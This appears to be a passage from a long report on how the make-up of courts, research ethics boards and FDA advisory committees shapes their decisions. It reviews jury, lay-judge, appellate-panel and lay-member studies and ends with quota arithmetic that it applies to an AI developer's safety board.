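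A 1985 study by Ceci, Peters and Plotkin looked at verdicts rather than opinions. It reported that two universities in the same city often treated an identical proposal differently, with one approving it without amendments and the other amending it or turning it down. Rosnow and colleagues, including Ceci, repeated this finding in a 1993 paper and listed several possible causes of inconsistency, including members' biases, the composition of the boards, the way committees interact, and state laws. State laws don't explain this case well, because two universities in one city are normally under the same state's laws. The other causes remain possible, as does Stark's explanation that each board follows its own precedents.

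To separate the effect of a board's members from that of its precedents and habits, a researcher needs an institution that stays the same while its members change for reasons unrelated to the case. If a chair sends the most worrying cancer trials to the board's oncologist, she will look strict whatever her views. Courts that choose judges or jurors at random avoid this problem. Different kinds of judges then hear similar cases on average, so any difference in outcomes beyond what chance would produce must come from the judges.

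### Juries and lay judges chosen by lot

Lawyers on each side of an American jury trial can reject prospective jurors, and they do so with the case in mind, so the makeup of the jury is not random. But the pool of people who turn up at the courthouse on a given day does vary by chance. In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2010), Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson used this variation to study felony trials in two Florida counties, comparing trials by the racial makeup of the pool rather than the jury.

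Juries from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared. That person could change who served without being seated, because a lawyer who rejected that person had fewer rejections left for others. Simply comparing conviction rates with the race of the seated jurors would have missed most of the effect, although people usually worry that such comparisons exaggerate the importance of membership.

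The same researchers have since studied Harris County, Texas, and the University of Gothenburg's *Courtroom Biases* summarizes the results. People from mainly white, high-income neighborhoods are heavily over-represented in the jury pool. Juries with more of these people are more likely to convict Black defendants and give them much longer sentences. After simulating sentences under fair representation, the researchers estimate that the unequal pool raises the median sentence for Black defendants by more than 50 percent and more than triples their chance of a life sentence when the law allows one.

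Race and neighborhood are at best indirect measures of what a juror believes. Party membership is a more direct one, and almost all lay judges in Swedish courts belong to a political party. Three of them decide a case with one professional judge when the defendant could go to prison. Parties nominate the lay judges, and a municipality or county council appoints them for four years, in proportion to each party's share of the seats. They are far from a cross-section of the public. In 2010, 46 percent were over 65 and only 16 percent were under 45.

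The court in Gothenburg assigns lay judges to cases essentially at random, and lawyers can't choose them. In *Politics in the Courtroom* (2015), Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson used more than 950 cases of crimes against people, from 2009 to 2012, to test whether the political parties of the three lay judges affected the verdict. They focused on parties away from the political center because most cases had at least one lay judge from each of the two main parties.

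When one of the three came from the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party opposed to immigration, defendants with Arabic names were 17 percentage points more likely to be convicted. When one came from the Left Party (Vänster), which has a feminist platform, convictions rose by 14 percentage points in cases with a female victim. These effects come from subsets of the 950 cases, so their exact sizes are somewhat uncertain, though they were robust to different methods of analysis.

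This is probably the best evidence that values matter on their own, because the lay judges did the same job, heard the same evidence in each case and had no special legal role tied to their party. Left-wing parties are generally softer on crime, but the Left Party's lay judges made convictions more likely when the victim was a woman, so a prediction based only on whether a lay judge was "tough" or "lenient" would have been wrong.

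The same lay judge sat with different people from case to case, so Anwar and colleagues could also see how a judge's vote changed depending on who else heard the case. Lay judges from both extremes drew centrist colleagues, especially less experienced ones, toward their own positions. To find out whether this altered verdicts, the researchers simulated a court in which judges did not influence one another and compared it with the real one.

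Most of the effect on verdicts came from cases where the extra member's own vote was decisive. Persuasion accounted for less. At least a third of the Left Party members' influence on colleagues' votes was of a kind that could decide a case, while for the Sweden Democrats that share was negligible. Much of the remaining influence came from lay judges who were going to lose anyway and voted with the majority to make the decision unanimous, which the researchers call dissent aversion.

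The real court was therefore unanimous much more often than the simulated one. Some unanimous IRB votes may happen the same way.

English juries show the same concentration on particular topics. After women were first allowed to serve in 1921, the overall conviction rate hardly changed, but convictions for sex offenses rose substantially, according to the Gothenburg summary. The gap in conviction rates between violent crimes with female victims and those with male victims also changed. A study of the overall conviction rate alone would have missed both changes. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a lottery, because other things may have changed in the same years.

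### Women on US appeals panels

Federal appeals in the United States usually go to panels of three judges. In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) asked whether female judges vote differently from male judges, and whether men vote differently when a woman is on the panel. They drew on four theories from earlier research that make different predictions.

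| Theory | Main idea | Do women vote differently? | Do men vote differently beside a woman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different voice | Men and women develop distinct worldviews | Yes, on most subjects | No |
| Representational | Female judges act on behalf of women as a group | Yes, on issues that particularly concern women | No |
| Informational | Women have useful knowledge from shared professional experience | Yes, where that knowledge is relevant | Yes, on the same subjects |
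| Organizational | Judges have the same training and work under the same constraints | No | No |

These four theories correspond fairly well to the four meanings of background. The different-voice theory is about identity, the representational theory is about values, the informational theory is about expertise, and the organizational theory is about professional training, which on this view overrides the other three.

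The appeals courts assign judges to panels with a "wheel", but Boyd and colleagues did not treat the assignments as truly random. One reason was the growing number of senior-status (semi-retired) judges. Another was that cases stay within their regional circuit, and some circuits have more liberal judges than others. A simple comparison could therefore confuse the effect of a woman's presence on a panel with the effect of being in a liberal circuit.

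They therefore matched each vote that a man cast on a panel with a woman to a vote by a man on an all-male panel that was otherwise as similar as possible. They estimated how likely each vote was to have come from a mixed panel, given facts such as the judge's ideology and the circuit, and paired votes with similar probabilities. The paired votes also had to come from the same year and from cases in which the lower court had ruled the same way. Matching can only balance what researchers have measured, but it avoids comparing conservative men in one circuit with liberal men in another.

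Boyd and colleagues examined 13 areas of law and found that a judge's sex had effects in only one, sex discrimination in employment. In those cases, a female judge was about 10 percentage points more likely than a similar male judge to side with the person alleging discrimination. A male judge was 12 to 14 points more likely to side with that person if a woman was on his panel. Only the informational theory predicts both results.

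In the raw figures for cases from 1995 to 2002, men on all-male panels sided with the plaintiff in about 30 percent of their votes. Men who sat with a woman did so in about 43 percent, and the women in about 44 percent, so men and women who sat together voted almost alike. The 10-point gap between men and women therefore probably understates how differently they would vote if they never sat together, because a female colleague had already influenced some of the men in that comparison.

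The evidence against an effect in the other 12 areas is stronger for some areas than for others. Boyd and colleagues had only 147 votes by men in environmental cases and 149 in campaign finance cases, too few to rule out a moderate effect, but they had 952 in sexual harassment cases and 1,648 in disability cases. The informational theory doesn't explain everything, because one would expect a woman's experience to be relevant in sexual harassment cases, and earlier researchers had reported effects there.

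The disability cases also show how a survey of IRB members could mislead. Before matching, female judges looked more liberal than male judges in these cases and in death penalty cases. The difference disappeared when Boyd and colleagues compared women with men of similar ideology, because female judges at the time were more liberal on average. Nobody made a similar adjustment when comparing the nurses with the physicians.

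Erikson (2022), in *Appellate court assignments as a natural experiment*, reanalyzed the sex discrimination cases by comparing mixed and all-male panels only within the same circuit and period, where he argued that the assignment of judges is close to random. He found an effect of similar size, so the result doesn't depend on Boyd and colleagues' matching method.

The reason the men changed their votes is less clear. They may have learned from a colleague who knew more about workplace discrimination, found it awkward to disagree with her, or wanted to avoid a dissent. Boyd and colleagues could not test these explanations properly because hardly any panels had two women and one man. Erikson found that male judges were more likely to join a colleague who sided with a female plaintiff if that colleague was a woman. If the men only wanted to avoid dissents, they should have joined a male colleague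 just as often. But men may be especially reluctant to dissent from a woman in a sex discrimination case, which would produce the same pattern.

Boyd and colleagues treat the difference between men's and women's votes as descriptive rather than causal, because nobody can assign a judge a different sex and rerun her career. A court can, however, put a different judge on the panel, and the effect on her colleagues is causal in that sense. This effect is more useful for a review board to know, but it doesn't show which part of the new member's background influenced the others, and a board that chose members by sex alone might not get the same result.

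### From courts to review boards

An obvious objection to comparing courts with review boards is that they do different things. A court decides a dispute between two sides, often a close one, by a binding vote. An IRB reviews every proposal, including the many that nobody objects to, and mostly negotiates changes with the researcher.

The Swedish results strengthen this objection. Most of the effect there came from pivotal votes, which are rare in an IRB that works by consensus. IRBs are also larger. A newcomer to the median South African committee is one of 16 members, rather than one of three or four. And if experienced colleagues are harder to sway, as in Gothenburg, a newcomer will struggle to influence a board whose members have served together for years.

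On American appeals panels, the main effect that Boyd and colleagues found was that one judge's presence changed the other judges' votes, which can happen without a contested vote. Fischman reanalyzed more than ten studies of how judges on a panel influence each other and concluded, according to Anwar and colleagues, that the results fit a strong norm of consensus. IRBs work under much the same norm. Appeals judges also have similar training and must follow precedent, while IRB members have few criteria for deciding whether a risk is "reasonable". Since one member can change the decisions of judges, who are more constrained, one member can probably change an IRB's decisions too.

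Negotiation also gives a member more ways to make a small difference. A juror votes to convict or acquit, but an IRB member can ask for one more blood test or a clearer warning, and colleagues who don't think it necessary may still accept the request.

So the differences between courts and boards are better reasons to expect a smaller effect on boards than to expect none. In the appeals courts, in Gothenburg and in England, the largest effects came when the newcomer knew or cared about something particular to the case. An outside security researcher on a safety body should therefore make the most difference when a model might help with cyberattacks, and perhaps none when the dispute is about how the model talks to teenagers.

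An effect like this would be hard to detect in an average over all cases. Suppose a new member raises the chance that a board demands a design change from 50 to 62 percent, about the same effect as a woman's presence had on the male judges, but only for the one proposal in ten that is open to real dispute. Over all proposals, the chance rises only from 50 to 51.2 percent. To detect that rise as reliably as in the earlier example about refusal rates, a researcher would need about 27,000 proposals reviewed with the member and 27,000 without. If independent readers identified the disputed proposals before the board saw them, about 265 disputed proposals reviewed with the member and 265 without would be enough.

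## Lay and unaffiliated members

IRBs include lay members in the hope that they will know or care about something their colleagues don't, but many boards can't say what that is.

### Four roles under one label

"Lay member" can mean someone who doesn't do science, someone who doesn't depend on the institution, someone who speaks for the community where researchers recruit, or someone who has taken part in research. Few lay members fit all four descriptions.

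Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining the board at Ochsner, a Louisiana health system, as a community member representing the public. He had been a research scientist for more than 50 years and had represented scientists on IRBs for 25 of them. He had also been based at Ochsner for a time, and he offered to join the board after talking to his own doctor, who chaired it. Butcher thinks his scientific background is an advantage, and it may well be, but he is a lay member only in that he no longer works there.

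Klitzman, in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, found similar cases when he interviewed 46 chairs, directors, administrators and members from 34 US institutions between 2007 and 2009. One woman had been her board's administrator and then its chair. She stayed on as a community member while managing the office of a research company whose protocols the board reviewed. Gremillion, Tolich and Bathurst (2015), in *Lay members of New Zealand research ethics committees*, describe a college or university committee that was made up entirely of employees and counted those in non-academic jobs as lay.

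Each role goes with a different reason for having lay members, and each reason predicts a different effect on decisions.

| Reason for the seat | Who suits it | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| To read the plan as an ordinary person would | A non-scientist | Consent forms get clearer, and the board defers studies with forms that nobody can follow |
| To resist the institution's interest in approving its own research | An unaffiliated member | The board gets stricter, mainly on studies that bring the institution money or prestige |
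| To speak for the people who live where the research takes place | A community representative | Decisions change on studies that could harm or offend that community, and rarely on others |
| To explain what taking part is like | A former research participant | The board asks for fewer tests or visits, or accepts risks that patients would gladly take |

An unaffiliated member who resists the institution should make a board stricter, while a former participant might make it more lenient, as the parents of children with cancer in Wendler's survey probably would. A researcher who counted both as "lay" could then find no effect of lay members because the two effects cancelled out. An AI developer would also have to choose between these roles. An outside security researcher on its safety body would be unaffiliated, but she would read a technical report much as the company's own engineers do.

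Most lay members of IRBs aren't ordinary readers either. In surveys from the 1980s that Gremillion and colleagues summarize, Porter found that 94 percent of 198 lay members were professionals and 72 percent had a master's degree or a doctorate. Lay members also don't all believe they speak for a community. Slaven, a community member quoted in the same article, tried to protect participants' rights but felt "pretty sure that I represent only myself" when she voted.

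### What community members do in meetings

The best evidence on how lay members behave comes from recordings of meetings. *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (Lidz, Simon and colleagues, 2012) uses "community members" to mean unaffiliated members. The researchers observed and taped 17 meetings that these members attended at large medical research centers, then coded the transcripts by who spoke and about what. They also interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff.

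Community members seldom served as primary reviewers and were hesitant to do so. They more often served as second or third reviewers, but took a less active part than other members in those roles. When they reviewed a study, they were more likely than other reviewers to focus on confidentiality.

Lay and unaffiliated members played a markedly greater role in discussing studies they weren't assigned to review. In those discussions, they focused more than other members did on consent disclosures (what the form tells participants about the study). They may contribute more when they have less responsibility because an assigned reviewer has to assess the whole protocol, including the science, while an unassigned member can wait for a subject she feels able to discuss. It is also easier to stand out in these discussions, since Candilis, Lidz and colleagues found that most unassigned members contribute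 little.

Lay members' focus on confidentiality is surprising because, according to Klitzman, the unaffiliated members in Rothstein and Phuong's survey were less likely than the nurses and physicians to call protecting confidentiality and privacy very important. Perhaps lay members discuss confidentiality because it is one of the few parts of a medical protocol they can judge without medical training, rather than because they care about it more than their colleagues do.

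Some lay members think that others should take the lead. *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009), an early presentation of the same project, reports that one lay member said lay people, pharmacists, lawyers and nurses belonged in the secondary role. An attorney on one of the boards said he couldn't make sense of "the medical side of things", so he checked whether the consent form described the study and its risks fairly. The early results also suggested that boards spent most of their time on reducing risk and on the quality of the research. They spent less time than the researchers had expected on the wording of consent forms, the subject lay members talked about most.

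Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a nonscientific view of the protocol and the consent form more than they represented the community. They looked for signs that these members saw themselves as a check on the institution's interests but reported none in the interviews or the meetings, according to a passage that Gremillion and colleagues quote. Of the four reasons for having lay members, the recordings clearly support only the first. The members may still have been independent, since a person with no stake in the hospital's income may judge its research more freely even if she doesn't think of that as her job.

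### How members and chairs see the job

In telephone interviews with 32 lay members of IRBs, 94% said that their main contribution was making consent forms simpler (Sengupta and Lo, 2003, *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members*). The members came from 11 IRBs that agreed to take part, out of 20 chosen at random from leading US academic medical institutions.

Allison, Abbott and Wichman (2008), in *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, surveyed non-scientists and scientists on the institutional review boards of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. About 25 non-scientists and 84 scientists replied. Nearly three-quarters of the non-scientists thought that reviewing the consent document was their primary duty. Two-thirds of the non-scientists and more than three-quarters of the scientists agreed that non-scientists represent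 the views of the community.

Lay members give mixed accounts of how others treat them. In Sengupta and Lo's interviews with 32 members, 94 percent had had positive experiences working with the scientists, but 88 percent had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by them. In interviews that Klitzman summarizes, 16 lay members from 11 institutions also wanted more respect from the rest of the board and were unsure whom they represented. Non-scientists at the National Institutes of Health were happier, reporting that they contributed actively to decisions and felt that others listened (Eder, 2023, *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*).

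Part of the problem is preparation. Seventy-eight percent of the members Sengupta and Lo interviewed wanted future lay members to get more intensive training. Two decades later, in *A Cross Sectional Survey of Recruitment Practices, Supports, and Perceived Roles*, Nicholls, Taylor and colleagues (2023) heard from 76 people who knew how their boards recruited. More than three-quarters said that lay members got no training beyond what other members got. Boards most often found lay members through referrals from existing members, which is convenient but probably favors people who resemble those members.

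Training might make community members less able to read as outsiders, though. One told Lidz's team that their value lay in trying "to stay as naïve as I can" when reading a study. Members in Sengupta and Lo's sample had served an average of eight years, and someone with that much experience can hardly read a consent form as a newcomer would. A board that wants an ordinary reader might do better to replace its community member often, while one that wants someone to challenge the physicians should train the member and keep them.

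Sengupta told Relias Media, in *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*, that a board's culture would change only if the scientists responded differently to lay members. Interviews from New Zealand give this some support. Lay people make up half of most committees there, and all eight whom Gremillion and colleagues interviewed described themselves as full and equal members. The researchers credit both the numbers and the high standing that a 1988 judicial inquiry into unethical medical research gave to lay members. Having more power didn't give the eight a clearer idea of how to use it, though. Most did not see themselves as representing any particular group, and their main concern was to protect participants. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and one of the researchers knew all the interviewees.

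British evidence on the balance of power is less encouraging. For *Medical Dominance within Research Ethics Committees*, Humphreys, Thomas and Martin interviewed ten expert and ten lay members of the independent committees that review phase I trials in the United Kingdom. They asked about topics including recruitment, length of service and training, and concluded from all the answers that the medical profession can shape ethics review. If doctors influence who becomes a lay member and what counts as competence, they may influence decisions without having to win many arguments in meetings.

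### Whether lay members change the verdict

This evidence might suggest that lay members change the discussion and the consent form but not the board's decision. They rarely lead a review, they say little about the science, and many feel intimidated by those who do discuss it. Rothstein drew a harsher conclusion from his own survey, telling Relias Media that putting more unaffiliated members on boards is "a waste of time" because they are hard to find, tend not to know the issues and defer to others, mainly physicians.

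Hardly anyone has tested this argument against boards' decisions. Lidz and colleagues measured who talked and about what, and the surveys and interviews asked people what they thought they contributed. None of these studies compared the decisions of boards that had more or fewer lay members, so they can't show that lay members have no effect on decisions. In the United States, no board may lawfully vote at a meeting unless a non-scientist is present, so researchers can't use lawful boards without one as a comparison group. They could still compare boards that have one lay member with boards that have four.

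A board can't approve a study unless participants will give informed consent, so a bad consent form is a reason to withhold approval. The argument is therefore also wrong to treat the form and the verdict as separate. One chair told Klitzman that his board gives extra weight to community members when it decides whether to table (defer) a protocol or ask only for minor revisions, and that it tables the study if the consent form isn't clear. Chlebowski's hospital board likewise deferred 13 studies partly because of lay members' worries. On both boards, lay members seem to have affected verdicts through their concerns about consent.

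When a board approves a study but requires a change to the consent form, that change is part of the outcome. If a member gets a warning about liver damage added to the form, and some patients then decide not to join, that member has made a difference.

There are also reasons to doubt that lay members improve consent forms. The 94 percent figure is their own opinion. Other members read the forms too, and one reviewer told Lidz and colleagues about imagining her or his mother trying to understand each one. If enough scientists do this, a board without lay members might ask for many of the same changes. But a chair told Klitzman that physicians find it very hard to read a form as someone with a sixth-grade education would, because they know all the words.

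Eder reports that IRBs have regularly failed to meet their own readability standards for consent forms. Similarly, in the 1970s survey, rewritten forms were on average no easier to read than the originals. Lay members may keep the forms from being even worse, or they may make changes that seem to simplify the forms but don't make them easier to understand. A researcher could test this by giving volunteers the versions from before and after a lay member's suggestions and measuring how much they understood.

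The University of Utah may offer a way to test how lay members affect a board's decisions. According to a CARE-Q webinar (2025), the university has set up a review panel, Panel C, for unaffiliated community members who are not scientists. If it gave the same protocols to Panel C and to an ordinary panel, a researcher could see which problems each one caught. The comparison would overstate what a lone lay member can do, since nobody on Panel C has to speak up in a room full of doctors. But it would show whether lay people notice problems that scientists miss. If they don't, seating plans and training courses would make little difference.

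### Consumer and patient votes at the FDA

Lay people cast recorded votes on the FDA's advisory committees, groups of mostly outside experts who advise the agency on whether to approve drugs. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings with votes between 2013 and 2022. On average, each meeting had one consumer representative, who speaks for the general public, and one patient representative, who speaks for patients or caregivers affected by the disease.

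These records have an advantage over most IRB data because all the members of a committee vote on the same drug after hearing the same presentations. If lay members and experts attend the same meetings, a difference between their votes can't come from one group having judged easier cases. But members who have listened to one another may vote more alike than they would alone, as with judges on American appeals panels.

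Zuckerman (2006), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, counted votes on six randomly chosen drug committees from 1998 to 2005. Consumer representatives voted for approval 27 of 36 times (75 percent). Physicians and members with only a scientific doctorate each did so 73 percent of the time. The three patients who voted were all in favor. Zuckerman concluded that doctors, scientists and consumers voted identically. But with only 36 consumer votes, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points in either direction, so consumer representatives could have been considerably stricter or more lenient than physicians. Several consumer representatives also had nursing, public health or doctoral degrees.

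*FDA Advisory Committees* (2013), a much larger count by the Searle Civil Justice Institute, did find differences in 5,719 votes on 416 drugs and biological products from 1997 to 2012. After adjusting for other factors, it found that consumer representatives were 22 percent less likely than experts to vote for approval, and patient representatives were 34 percent more likely. The study mainly examined whether financial ties to drug companies affected votes, and the institute's board included senior lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline.

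These percentages appear to refer to odds (the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote), so the differences in voting rates are smaller than they sound. Experts voted for approval about 63 percent of the time, which is odds of about 1.7 to 1. Odds 22 percent lower give a consumer representative a 57 percent chance of voting yes, and odds 34 percent higher give a patient representative a chance of just under 70 percent. The raw voting rates are close to these figures. The institute's summary gives no margin of error for either difference, so the true gaps could be smaller or larger.

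A researcher who put consumers and patients into a single "lay" category, with one of each at every meeting, would find almost no difference between how lay members and experts vote, because the average of 57 and 70 percent is close to the experts' 63 percent. The difference between consumer and patient representatives also fits the reasons for having them. A consumer representative thinks of everyone who might take the drug, including people it could harm, while a patient representative often knows what it is like to have no good treatment.

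The pivotal-member formula gives a rough estimate of how much this could change a committee's advice. Suppose the example board needs four votes to recommend a drug, and each member is an expert who independently votes yes 63 percent of the time. Any six members then split three-three about 25 percent of the time. Replacing the seventh with a consumer representative would lower the chance of a recommendation by about 0.06 × 0.25, or 1.5 percentage points. A patient representative would raise it by slightly more.

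The effect of the vote alone is probably smaller on real committees, which are larger and whose members tend to agree. Zuckerman found that two-thirds of the recommendations to approve a drug were unanimous. When the Searle Civil Justice Institute removed the votes of every member with a financial conflict, most of whom were experts, only five results changed in the whole sample. More recent committees may be more divided, since Kanter and Mankowitz cite a figure that at least 60 percent of votes were not unanimous. The FDA has said that members have an impact mainly by contributing to the discussion, which vote counts can't measure. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, doesn't separate the effect of non-expert voters.

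The FDA's medical device panels show why it is risky to judge members' influence by how much they talk. Consumer and patient representatives had no vote on these panels in the period Zuckerman studied, but experts from outside medicine did. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues analyzed 49 meetings from 2011 to 2016 in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (2022). The average member spoke about 1,250 words per meeting. Experts who were neither physicians nor biostatisticians, such as engineers, pharmacists and bioethicists, spoke about 210 fewer words than physicians, yet their odds of voting against a device rather than for it were more than twice those of physicians. These members were experts, so the result doesn't show how lay people would vote. But it shows that quiet members may not be deferring to anyone, which weakens the case against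 lay members based on how little they say in IRB meetings.

Consumer and patient representatives may not be independent of the companies whose drugs are under review. In 38 percent of the meetings that Kanter and Mankowitz studied, at least one of the two lay representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. In 11 percent, the money came from the company whose drug the committee was reviewing. On the committee for nervous system drugs, consumer representatives had ties to industry-funded groups at 89 percent of meetings. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests* reports that public interest groups have complained to the FDA that many consumer seats are empty or filled by people with links to universities, industry or patient groups.

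Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether such ties affect votes. In the older Searle data, which used the FDA's narrower definition of a conflict, consumer representatives with a conflict voted for approval 69 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those without one. The figures for patient representatives were 86 and 68 percent. Either gap could be due to chance. The difference among experts was less than two points. If the gaps are real, financial ties sway the members who represent the public more than they sway the experts, whose conflicts get most of the attention.

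## Quotas and reserved seats

A typical FDA advisory committee has one consumer representative alongside many experts. Governments that want lay members to have more influence can reserve more seats for them, and several have done so for research review.

### One seat, a share or a majority

A quota can guarantee lay members a minimum number of seats, a fixed share of the seats, or a majority. A minimum number matters less as a board grows. A US IRB needs only one non-scientist whether it has five members or 25, so the guaranteed share is 20 percent on the smaller board and 4 percent on the larger. A one-third rule would guarantee two seats on the smaller board and nine on the larger. With a guaranteed majority, lay members could stop a study that every scientist on the board supports, if they agreed with one another.

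In *Research ethics committees in the regulation of clinical research*, Hemminki (2016) compared the rules in four countries around 2010. The table also includes Sweden's animal research committees, where about half the members are laypeople, as on most committees in New Zealand.

| Committees | Lay members required | Guaranteed lay seats out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| United States | One non-scientist and one unaffiliated member, who may be the same person | 1 |
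| Canada | One community representative | 1 |
| Finland | Two | 2 |
| England | A third of members | 3 |
| Sweden (animal research) | Half, not counting the chair | 3 |

A quota reserves seats for outsiders but doesn't ensure that they attend. Suppose four of the example board's seven members are outsiders, each with a 0.6 probability of voting to block a dangerous release, compared with 0.2 for an insider. When everyone attends, the board needs four votes to block the release and does so 33.5 percent of the time. If two of the outsiders are away, it needs three votes out of five, and the chance falls to 22.7 percent, close to the 21.4 percent for a full board with only three outsiders.

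A quorum rule can prevent this. US boards can't vote on a study without a non-scientist, but one is enough, however many the board has. Sweden had a stricter rule in the 1990s, according to an inquiry published by Regeringen (1998), the Swedish government. An animal research committee could decide a case only if the chair and at least six other members took part, and half of those members had to be lay. If a lay member was absent, a scientist might therefore have to sit out the vote too. Under this rule, the Gothenburg committee had to postpone several cases in 1996 because two members had withdrawn over conflicts of interest.

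### Why comparing countries proves little

It is hard to test these quotas by comparing approval rates across countries, because committees in different countries do different jobs. Hemminki found that Finnish committees judged a study's scientific quality themselves, while English committees asked for evidence of it. Researchers normally came to English meetings to answer questions but seldom came to Finnish ones. A committee that can clear up a misunderstanding on the spot has less reason to defer a study, however many lay members it has. Finnish law also defined medical research so narrowly that much research on health care never had to go before a committee.

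Two extreme cases show how misleading approval rates can be. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* (Kudaibergenova and Jain, 2026) examined 138 applications to a public health committee in Kyrgyzstan. The committee's own procedures required lay members. The study found none in the records, but the records left about half the panelists unidentified. The committee approved 55 percent of applications without asking for changes and rejected none. In the mid-1990s, Swedish animal research committees approved nearly 90 percent without changes and refused about 1 percent.

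These approvals and refusals don't show whether lay members make a committee lenient or strict, because one committee reviewed public health studies and the others reviewed animal experiments. The difference in refusals could also be luck, since a committee that refused one in a hundred applications on average would review 138 applications without a refusal about a quarter of the time.

### Half the seats in Sweden

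Sweden's animal research committees come closest in medicine to testing a large lay share. They review experiments before they start and decide by vote, and they have all had the same quota since the late 1980s. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Research animal ethics committees*, each of the six committees currently has 14 members: a chair and vice chair who are lawyers, six researchers or animal care staff, and six lay people. Two of the lay members come from animal welfare organizations, and political parties supply the other four. If everyone votes, the researchers and staff can't approve an experiment without votes from the lawyers or lay members.

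This makes Sweden a useful check on Hansen and colleagues' suspicion that approval rates are high because researchers dominate the committees. *Animal Research Regulation*, a review article, describes the same suspicion about committees where scientists outnumber lay members. Regeringen reports that Swedish committees refused only 50 of 4,880 applications from 1995 to 1997. That approval rate, about 99 percent, was no lower than the 98 percent in the US sample that Hansen and colleagues cited. These figures can't show that the Swedish quota had no effect, but taking away the researchers' majority is evidently not enough to make refusals common.

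Only two of the 13 refusals in 1996 were clearly ethical judgments that weighed the experiment's value against the harm to the animals. In one, the Uppsala committee decided that the study's real purpose, finding a drug against obesity, did not justify using animals. Most of the other refusals were on formal grounds, such as an incomplete application or a missing permit.

Lay members did put their disagreement on record. At least one member formally dissented in about a fifth of the approvals, whereas Stark saw nothing stronger than an abstention at the US boards she observed. A few people wrote most of these dissents. The four who dissented most often in 1996 were three animal welfare representatives and a politician, and each objected to about four cases per meeting. They mostly questioned the purpose of the experiment or thought the animals would suffer too much. Researchers dissented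 from an approval in only one recorded case in three years. Staffan Persson, of the animal protection group NSMPD, compiled these figures from the minutes for the inquiry.

Committees with the same quota also behaved very differently. Some attached changes to 2 percent of their approvals and others to 25 percent. Members dissented from about a quarter of approvals in Gothenburg and Uppsala, but from only 5 to 8 percent in one of Stockholm's two committees. Part of the difference in changes may arise because, in some committees, a small group of members met the applicant beforehand, and any changes they agreed on then were not counted.

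Committees also sometimes disagreed with their own earlier decisions. *The refining influence of ethics committees on animal experimentation in Sweden* (2003) reports that several of the projects they wanted changed between 1989 and 2000 were up for renewal, having been approved before. The members might have changed in the meantime, or the same members might have learned about gentler methods.

More recent approvals look much the same. In *Approved Ambiguities*, Jörgensen, Weber and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 44 of the new projects the committees decided on in 2020. The committees had approved all 44 for the full five years the applicants wanted. With a sample this small, the true refusal rate could have been as high as about 7 percent.

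### Before and after the lay share rose

The reform that introduced the half-lay quota should give better evidence than a comparison with other countries. When Sweden set up its committees in 1979, lay people, researchers and animal staff each had a third of the seats. By 1985 the committees had handled about 7,000 cases and advised against two of them. Arne Engström, who led an official inquiry into their work, wanted to keep the one-third share. The government chose half, arguing that more lay members would lead to a more rounded discussion of whether an experiment was necessary, and parliament agreed in 1988.

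The refusal rate rose more than thirtyfold, from two in 7,000 cases to 50 in 4,880, but most of the increase probably had little to do with lay members. The 7,000 cases included mild experiments that researchers only had to report, so the committees had little occasion to refuse them. Birgitta Forsman, who studied the committees for her doctoral dissertation, also noticed that some refusals now worked like the postponements of earlier years, with researchers returning with lightly revised applications. She did find that the committees had become slightly more willing to refuse.

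Forsman found no radical change after the reform, according to Regeringen. The committees seemed to ask for changes about as often as before, and a few radical lay members still accounted for most of the dissents. The most direct evidence available therefore suggests that the extra lay seats had little effect.

The Swedish evidence isn't conclusive, because the reform changed much more than the quota. The committees now had to review nearly every experiment, and no experiment could begin until the full committee had considered it. The committees also shrank (Stockholm's once had 45 members), so each member had far more work. A larger lay share might have made the committees stricter while the heavier workload made them less thorough. Because Sweden changed all its committees at the same time, Forsman had no unreformed ones to compare them with. The comparison would have been much more informative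 if the government had raised the lay share in half the regions a few years before the rest.

Lay members may also have had less to gain from extra seats than it appears. Under the old system, a group of three members, one from each category, could let an experiment start immediately if they all agreed. Otherwise, the case went to the full committee, which might meet only twice a year. A single lay member could therefore delay an experiment for months, so researchers had a reason to meet her objections even when lay people had only a third of the seats.

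### Is a lone member a token?

Supporters of larger quotas often argue that a lone member is a token, and that a minority needs a critical mass, enough members to support one another, before it has real influence. *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement* describes an international forum on animal research where participants suggested adding community members to committees that have only one alongside a majority of university scholars. One participant objected that diverse views matter more than numbers, and that larger numbers don't guarantee diversity.

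Part of the case for larger numbers is arithmetic. The table shows how often the example board would block a dangerous release. In the middle column, all members vote independently. In the last column, the outsiders all vote the same way, with a 60 percent chance of voting to block.

| Outsiders among seven members | Outsiders vote independently | Outsiders vote as a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
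| 1 | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 47.1% | 60.0% |

When the outsiders vote independently, the first adds about three percentage points to the board's chance of blocking a dangerous release, the second about six, the third about nine and the fourth about 12. Each outsider makes it more likely that the other members are one vote short of blocking, so the next outsider's vote is decisive more often. A lone outsider therefore looks like a token even if she speaks freely. The effect grows steadily, with no jump even when the fourth outsider gives them a majority. A board with four outsiders still lets through two-thirds of dangerous releases, mostly because the outsiders disagree with one another.

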